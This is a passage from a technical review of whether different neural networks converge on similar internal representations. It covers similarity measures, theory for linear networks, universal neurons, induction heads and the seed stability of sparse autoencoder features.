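$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two networks after scaling, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau = 0.01$. The average calibrated scores, as a share of the scores without weights, fell at almost the same rate:

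| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter tolerance reduces every weight unless the lengths are equal. The increase in similarity with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. According to You and colleagues, structure converges both locally and globally, while distances converge much less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

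The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence for global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs. The main experiment also used only 1,024 pictures, so the objection that agreement may disappear in a denser collection still stands.

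### A possible cause of shared neighbours

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suggest that what networks share is information about which attributes each input has. In their model, the representation of an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = A\,(Z(x) \odot M(x)) + \eta(x).$$

$Z(x)$ has a 1 for each attribute that the input has and a 0 for every other attribute. $M(x)$ gives the strength of each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $A$ contains one direction per attribute, and $\eta(x)$ is error. Only $Z$ is the same in every network. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the error is small, the dot product of two inputs is roughly

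$$\langle f(x_1), f(x_2)\rangle \approx \sum_{i\ \text{shared}} M_i(x_1)\,M_i(x_2).$$

A photograph of a cat on a sofa will then usually be closer to one of a dog on a sofa than to one of an aeroplane, because it shares more attributes with the dog photograph. How much closer depends on the strengths of the attributes, which differ between networks. The argument holds only if they don't differ too much. In the rectangles example, tripling the weight on time of day changed every nearest neighbour.

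Several experiments fit this account. Features from sparse autoencoders were often more similar across models than the activations they came from. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling also increased alignment, which suggests that some differences between models are easy to remove. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if more training examples reduce the error. Fehlauer and colleagues had found that the outputs of models trained with different seeds also agreed more on common words.

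The sparse autoencoder result calls for some caution because McCann's autoencoder reconstructed random noise almost perfectly. But features fitted to unrelated noise would match across models only by chance, so the higher alignment suggests that the autoencoders discard some of what is specific to each model.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Shuffling corrects for chance similarity, but two representations can also be similar for trivial reasons. If two networks encoded only the average colour of each photograph, their representations would match far better than shuffled ones, even though neither network had learned anything about objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) includes controls that help rule this out.

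They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they measured the similarity between every pair of photographs, using the layer before the output, and broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One might give high weights to animals, for example, and another to red things. To compare two models, the researchers matched their dimensions one to one. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights in two matched dimensions, their similarity is

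$$s = \frac{(w \cdot w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}.$$

A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its matches in the other 161 models, corrected by shuffling the photographs.

Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. The practical ceiling was 0.84, the median agreement between separate runs on the same model, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of it. Random noise, the raw pixels of the photographs and untrained networks all scored near the bottom. The shared dimensions therefore depend on training, and neither the pixels nor the architecture alone can explain them.

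Mahner and colleagues also asked people to look at the highest-weighted photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. People could find no theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions reflected the kind of object shown, sometimes combined with its appearance. But on average, removing a universal dimension harmed the reconstruction of a model's similarity table no more than removing a dimension peculiar to that model. Much of each model's representation is therefore not widely shared.

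The results for the Platonic hypothesis are mixed. Models with more parameters did not have more universal dimensions, and neither did models with higher ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04), though a simple reading of the hypothesis predicts an increase in both cases. But accuracy on one task is a narrower test of ability than the range of tasks Huh and colleagues used. Models trained on single visual tasks such as removing noise had low universality, and among four models that differed only in training data, the one trained only on faces scored lowest. This fits the idea that fewer representations can meet varied demands. The number of universal dimensions also correlated with how well a model predicted human similarity judgements (0.76) and recordings from macaque visual cortex (0.74).

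Another way to avoid the effects of size is to follow the same networks through training. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. In each model, a fixed vision network processed the images and a trainable transformer made the predictions. The researchers measured neighbour overlap between each of these transformers and one from a reference model. When the vision network was also a transformer, the overlap generally rose over the first ten passes through the data. Width and depth didn't change during training, so they can't explain the rise. Similarity between the vision networks can't fully explain it either, because overlap usually dropped when the signal first entered the trainable transformer and recovered only with further training.

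The model with a ResNet vision network did not converge with the others, although it had the same prediction task. It also performed worst in four of the five test environments. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it failed to converge because it was not capable enough, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, or because of its architecture, as a critic could.

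## Same behaviour with different representations, and the reverse

Two networks can give the same outputs from very different hidden layers, or different outputs from the same hidden layer. Simple algebra shows both in a linear network with two weight matrices. The first matrix turns an input $x$ into the hidden layer $h = W_1x$, and the second turns $h$ into the output $W_2W_1x$.

### Reshaping a hidden layer without changing the output

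For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1).$$

A second network with weights $GW_1$ and $W_2G^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the first for every input, but its hidden activations are $Gh$ instead of $h$.

Suppose that $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the identity matrix, and that the inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their hidden-layer representations are at right angles. Let $G$ add three times the second coordinate to the first. The hidden-layer representations become $(4, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, which point in nearly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.98). The new output weights subtract three times the second coordinate from the first, so the outputs are still $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

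Reshaping a layer like this usually lowers CKA but leaves CCA at 1. A hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores. If we add a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero to one network, it can respond to anything in the input without affecting the output, and even an unrestricted linear map may not predict its activations from the other network's hidden layer.

Networks with identical hidden representations can also behave differently. In the earlier example of cats and dogs photographed by day and night, one neuron separated day from night and the other separated cats from dogs. Suppose two networks have this same hidden layer, but one outputs the sign of the first neuron and the other outputs the sign of the second. The hidden layers get a perfect score on every similarity measure, but the outputs disagree on two of the four photographs. If both networks used the same neuron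 with output weights of opposite sign, they would disagree on all four.

### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They distinguish four classes of solution by what else the weights minimise. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

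| Class | What the weights also minimise | Arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |

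Braun and colleagues call the representations in the first two classes task-agnostic, because how similarly the network represents two inputs depends on which of the many possible sets of weights it has. In the last two classes the representations are task-specific, meaning that the training data alone determine this similarity.

Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden activations formed an elephant when displayed as a picture. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items close in the hierarchy had similar representations. The minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the hierarchy and the similarity of the input vectors.

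A network with one hidden neuron shows why minimising the weight norm restricts the hidden representation. If the output must be four times the input, the two weights could be 2 and 2, or 0.1 and 40. The sum of their squares is 8 for the first pair and about 1,600 for the second. Minimising this sum therefore prevents the network from shrinking its hidden activations and compensating with large output weights. In wider networks the same trade-off applies to every direction in the hidden layer, so the hidden representation can only be rotated or reflected.

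Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random among equally good solutions and compared their hidden layers as the networks moved. How well linear regression predicted one layer from another depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA scores involving task-agnostic solutions fluctuated unpredictably. Scores between the two task-specific classes stayed constant but were below 1 even when both networks computed the same function.

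### Robustness to noise

If so many representations work equally well, networks must arrive at task-specific ones for some other reason. Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages. The first two, robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data, depend only on the product of the weight matrices, $W_2W_1$, and so put no constraint on $G$. For example, random input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises the expected error by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$.

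The third, robustness to noise in the weights, does constrain the hidden layer. If we add 0.1 to both weights in the one-neuron example, the product of 2 and 2 rises from 4 to 4.41, while the product of 0.1 and 40 rises from 4 to 8.02. Large output weights amplify errors in the first layer, and large hidden activations amplify errors in the second. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples, the expected error is

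$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum in brackets. A linear network that is as robust as possible to noise in its weights must therefore have a task-specific representation, though a network that is only fairly robust still has some freedom in its representation.

Ordinary training might also favour one arrangement. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies linear networks of any depth. Almost all of their lowest-error solutions are unaligned, because of the same freedom to insert $G$. But Ziyin and Chuang model the randomness of SGD as a slight bias towards solutions with small gradients, and prove that all the solutions favoured by this bias have the same representation up to rotation and uniform scaling. This holds for networks of different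 widths and depths, even if one network's inputs are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The proof assumes that the errors left after training don't depend on the input, which may not be true of real data.

### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues altered trained networks instead. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 images until they looked like two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, though its exact outputs could change.

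They also altered networks in three ways that preserve the output exactly: rescaling neurons, adding neurons with no outgoing weight, and duplicating neurons while halving the outgoing weights. Across networks from eight random initialisations, all three changes made test error rise faster with noise in the weights. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. The results fit the linear theory, although two of the changes also added weights for the noise to disturb.

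*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives a theory for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the layer gets wider, a network can have a larger range of RSA scores without changing its function, up to limits that don't depend on the function. For example, we can copy another network's neurons into the hidden layer, set their outgoing weights to zero, and scale up their activations until they dominate the similarity score. Under certain conditions, minimising the weight norm leaves only one possible arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer.

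This weakens Huh and colleagues' argument that networks that can do more tasks have fewer representations to choose from. If networks get wider as their tasks get harder, the number of possible representations doesn't have to shrink unless something else, such as a preference for small weights, limits it.

Most of these results show that such networks exist, not that training would produce them. The same paper gives a small example in which training did produce them. It trained 1,000 networks with two hidden neurons to tell whether two inputs had opposite signs, and 296 succeeded. Most of these fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Both families classified all four training inputs correctly but computed different functions on other inputs.

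### What a layer makes available and what the network uses

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict Braun and colleagues. Write $I(X; B \mid A)$ for the information that a representation $B$ adds about the input $X$ for someone who already knows another representation, $A$. Almudévar and Ortega count two representations as similar when neither adds anything to the other:

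$$I(X; B \mid A) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X; A \mid B) = 0.$$

They call the two functionally similar for a task if the same equations hold with the correct answer $Y$ in place of $X$. When the input determines the answer, a representation that adds no information about the input also adds none about the answer, so the first kind of similarity implies the second. The reverse doesn't follow, because the representations may differ in information that is irrelevant to the task.

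A representation may also contain information that is too hard to extract. A second version of the result therefore considers only information that a chosen family of maps, such as linear maps, can extract. In the linear case, if $B = MA$ for some matrix $M$, and the output weights $w$ give the right answer from $B$, then the weights $wM$ give the same answer from $A$.

The apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "functional". Almudévar and Ortega ask whether ideal output layers could do a task equally well from either representation. Braun and colleagues ask what each network's own output weights compute. In the photograph example, both networks' hidden layers encode the animal and the time of day, so they are functionally similar for either task in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, even though the networks give different answers. Similar representations are therefore good evidence that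 one network's layer could support the other's task, but they don't show that both networks perform it.

The two papers agree that networks can do the same task with different representations. Whether two networks' representations count as different depends on which maps between them are allowed.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. The probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of a network's accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with much lower similarity also passed this test. But they compared only networks trained on the same dataset, so the experiment didn't cover networks that use similar representations for different purposes. The proof also requires exact equivalence. If a map recovers 99% of a layer's variance, a task could depend on the missing 1%.

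CKA and CCA also measure what can be read out. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a random target, which assigns a desired output to each input. For each target, they fit the best linear readout from each layer, with a penalty on large weights. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outputs of the two readouts, then

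$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle r_1, r_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_1\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_2\rVert^2}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over targets. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights gives the average squared correlation from CCA. Because the average covers random targets, most of which neither network was trained on, a high score can hide a difference on the one task that matters.

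### When outputs do fix the representation

Outputs can determine a network's last hidden layer under stricter conditions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that score each possible answer by the dot product of the last hidden layer with a vector for that answer, as many classifiers and language models do. If two such models with equally wide last layers give exactly the same probabilities for every input, those layers can differ only by an invertible linear map $G$. The result requires both the activations and the answer vectors to span the whole layer, which rules out neurons that don't affect the output.

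Two models can give answers nearly equal probabilities and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the answer vectors got longer, while the average canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001. Longer vectors make the models more confident, so the probabilities of unlikely answers have almost no effect on the divergence, even though they still reflect how the layer is arranged.

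They found something similar in two classifiers trained on small photographs, each with only two neurons in its last hidden layer. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that models can perform equally well with different representations. It doesn't show that such models can produce nearly identical outputs, because the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1.

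### Digit classifiers trained in opposite orders

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) asked whether differences in early training disappear when two networks later train on the same data. Each pair of small digit classifiers started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order.

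In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, with a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. At that point they still disagreed on 3.06% of images, and their CKA, averaged over two layers, was 0.861 on average, out of a maximum of 1. In a separate run with five pairs, CKA was 0.810 after 50,000 updates on the shared data, so longer training had not removed the difference. CKA was 0.838 in five pairs that learned all ten digits from the start but saw upright and rotated images in opposite orders.

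Mutlu then trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations of the last hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the average accuracy from the two training orders differed by 0.09 percentage points, within a preset margin of 0.5. With 50 images per digit, the difference was 0.58 points. The two orders therefore produced layers with nearly the same linearly readable information about the digits, but one order made that information slightly easier to learn from few examples.

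The networks behaved less alike than their similar accuracy suggests. After 10,000 shared updates, their average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, so they could disagree on at most 2.9% of images. They disagreed on 2.7%, so they made mostly different mistakes, assuming that Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images. Mutlu tested only one small architecture on one simple dataset and compared representations mainly with CKA. The study also included no pairs that differed only in seed, so it is unclear whether reversing the training order makes networks differ more than changing the seed would.

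## Matching neurons, attention heads and learned features

Implementation universality concerns whether individual parts of one network, such as neurons, have counterparts in another. A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show this, so researchers search the second network for the best match to each part of the first. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look fairly good by chance, so the search needs a control.

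### Correlating neurons between seeds

Gurnee and colleagues carried out the founding study for language models. They took five versions of GPT2-medium trained from different seeds, ran the same 100 million tokens of text through each, and recorded how active every neuron was on every token. If $v^i$ is the list of activations of neuron $i$ in model $a$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its correlation with neuron $j$ in model $m$ is

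$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

For each neuron in the first model, they kept the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

As a control, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix that approximately rotates them. This replaces every neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They then searched these mixtures for the best match in the same way. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average gap between the two results:

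$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\big(r_i^m - \bar r_i^m\big),$$

where $r_i^m$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, $\bar r_i^m$ is its highest correlation with any mixture, and the sum covers the four other models. Suppose that a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and that the best mixture reaches 0.3 in each. Its excess correlation is $0.85 - 0.3 = 0.55$.

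Shuffling the tokens, as Gröger and colleagues shuffle inputs, would test whether the two models' activations are related at all, which they almost certainly are because both models process the same text. A rotation keeps nearly all the information in a layer and changes only the axes, so it tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do. If neurons were not a privileged basis, the excess would be close to zero. The measure is strict. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, a neuron that some random mixture matches at 0.5 or more can't have an excess above 0.5, however well its real counterpart matches it.

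Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.27%, though they also print 1.23%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT2-small, so size alone can't explain the difference between those two models.

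Neurons that matched well in one model usually matched well in all four. A neuron's best correlation differed by only 0.05 on average between the most and least similar models. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

Two networks may divide the same features among their neurons differently, so the models may share more than 1% to 4% of their features.

### What activates universal neurons

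The universal neurons differed from the rest in ways that suggest each responds to one specific thing. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. They also had large weights, which training penalised, so they were presumably useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

To find out what activated them, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token with $y = 1$ if it has some property, such as containing a digit, and $y = 0$ otherwise. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains:

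$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every token that contains a digit and 0 on all others would score 1, because its activation doesn't vary within either group. These tests and manual inspection produced several families:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where or how often they appear |
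|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet, a kind of unigram neuron | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's absolute position in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
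| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Many examples, hard to test for automatically |

Many universal neurons also had near duplicates within the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly the same weights, so they may respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rarer ones. Duplicates make one-to-one matching somewhat arbitrary. They also complicate ablation, because removing one neuron may change little if its duplicates have the same effect.

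### What neurons cause

A neuron's incoming weights determine what activates it, and its outgoing weights determine how it affects later layers. If two neurons had the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, their activations would have a correlation of 1, even though their effects would cancel.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated each GPT-2 neuron's direct effect on the next-token prediction by multiplying its outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. In the later layers, they found prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons, which lower the scores of such a group. They also found partition neurons, which raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest.

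Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens may therefore be active in the same places as one that raises it, and a search based on activations could pair the two. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many such neurons, each with its own errors, into a better-calibrated estimate.

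The distribution of these types was very similar in all five seeds. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. This is a looser match than a high correlation between two neurons, because it shows that the same types appear at similar depths but not that each neuron has a counterpart.

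The effect of entropy neurons would not show up in their activations or their direct effects on token scores. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any token's score, because it writes to the residual stream in a direction that the final prediction step maps close to zero. Writing in this direction still increases the stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides everything in the stream by a larger number, which brings the token scores closer together.

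Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If LayerNorm divides by a number twice as large, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The order is unchanged, but the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at higher values. Entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. Another neuron, with nearly opposite outgoing weights, lowered the entropy. GPT2-small had a clearer pair of neurons with these opposing effects. But in some cases raising the first neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so it is uncertain whether the model normally uses it to control confidence.

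Other neurons act on attention heads. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the first token means less for the rest. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the output from attending to the first token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A neuron that directs a head's attention to the first token can therefore almost switch the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one such neuron's contribution to a head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

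### Induction heads

An induction head also depends on an earlier component. Suppose that a text contains the name "Marta Okafor" and later reaches "Marta" again, and that each name is one token. The model can predict "Okafor" as follows:

1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "Marta" and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head, in a later layer, produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Marta".
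3. The key at "Okafor" contains the information from step 1, so it matches the query and the induction head attends to "Okafor".
4. The induction head copies information about "Okafor" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output becomes part of the second head's key. Without the previous-token head, the induction head couldn't locate the position after the earlier "Marta".

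The usual way to detect induction heads is to give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. No phrase learned in training can help it predict the second copy, so it has to use the first. If the sequence has $L$ tokens and $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ from position $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A^h_{i,\,i-L+1}.$$

Position $i - L$ holds the earlier copy of the current token, and position $i - L + 1$ holds the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores 1. With $L = 50$, a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014.

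This score shows where a head attends but not what it does with the information, just as a neuron's activations don't show its effect. Researchers therefore also check whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to, and whether ablating it makes the model's predictions worse. Barez and colleagues report that ablation confirms the role of induction heads in small attention-only models. The heads appear abruptly during training, just as the models become much better at using earlier text.

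*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows this connection in a simplified setting. A small model received labelled items and had to recall the label of a repeated item. The analysis reduced the model's weights to 19 numbers, three of which grew much larger than the rest. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head, and its emergence drove the fall in the loss. When training could change only these three numbers, the head emerged slightly faster. The result suggests that induction heads recur because they are an easily learned solution to a common problem, although real text contains many other patterns.

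*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found induction heads in many transformer language models. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves a token by matching the text before it. This is good evidence for weak universality, but it doesn't establish strong universality, because two heads that both score highly on random tokens may still behave differently on ordinary text.

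Wang and colleagues also studied Mamba, a language model with no attention heads. It keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and like a transformer, it can complete repeated sequences. In the version they tested, the state in layer 17 was mainly responsible for this. One step combined each token with the one before it, and the state stored the pair. Mamba and a transformer can therefore use the same method with different components, so a search for matching attention heads would miss the similarity.

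### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Matching neurons works poorly when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on each network and match the features in the learned dictionaries. They can match features by when they activate, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons, or by the directions they add to the reconstructed activations. Comparing directions directly works only between dictionaries for the same layer of the same network, because different networks may use rotated coordinates.

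Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. The average correlation for these best matches was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, so comparing only neurons would have missed most of what the models had in common.

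The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but react most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. A simple average of the correlations can understate agreement on complex features, and it also depends on how many simple features the dictionaries contain.

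### Shared feature spaces

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched features are also arranged similarly across models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they may also be close in another, even if both are rotated relative to the first.

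The researchers first paired features by how well their activations correlated. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and kept only one-to-one pairs in which the tokens that activated them most overlapped. They then put the directions of the paired features into two matrices, one row per feature, and compared the matrices with SVCCA and RSA. The result depends on how well they paired the features, whereas in most uses of these measures the rows are inputs, which are already matched.

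SVCCA gave 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The distances between features agreed much less well, with an RSA score of only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. Some groups of related features also matched closely. In two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. But country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

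The filters typically kept only about 20% of the pairs, so the high scores apply to features that already matched well and don't show how the rest of each dictionary compares. Lan and colleagues accept this and claim only that the models share similar subspaces. They also compared a trained Pythia model with a copy that had random weights and found little similarity, so the shared arrangement doesn't come from the text alone.

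### Training one dictionary on several networks

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on several networks at once. If $a^{(m)}(x)$ is the activation of network $m$ on input $x$, a typical crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{\text{enc}}^{(m)} a^{(m)}(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(m)}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)} f(x) + b^{(m)}.$$

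Each feature has one activation for all the networks and a separate direction in each network. A feature is shared by two networks if its direction has a similar length in both, and appears to belong to only one of them if the length is close to zero in the other.

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders in 2025. These compute features from one network at a time and use them to rebuild the activations of all the networks being compared. This favours features that the autoencoder can read from any network and that help rebuild the others.

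Joint training can make a shared feature look exclusive to one network. The usual crosscoder penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction in each network, so training may shrink a weak but real direction to zero. A jointly trained dictionary also starts from random weights, so another run could divide the activations into different features.

### How dictionaries vary with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this variation. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They then paired the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched the encoder or the decoder, with a cosine similarity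 of at least 0.7 in both.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine seeds of the Pythia dictionary, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated.

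Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 dictionaries from this collection, so the shared seed may have made some of them more alike. However, the layers they compared have different widths, so the dictionaries for those layers can't have started from identical weights.

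Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They propose that representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns texts into vectors, and counted one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

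| Features in each dictionary | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matching features falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises. This fits the idea that common features are stable and that dictionaries differ mainly in rarer ones. 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. Part of the fall in the last row may be because the largest dictionaries could use 64 features at a time and the smaller ones 32. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features reduces the overlap between seeds.

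Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features vary. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. If $e_i$ is a feature's direction in one dictionary and $e_j^{(k)}$ are the directions in the $k$-th of $N = 95$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

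The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features were active less than half as often and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstructed activations or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. So even when two dictionaries differ a lot, the differences may be in features that matter little to the model.

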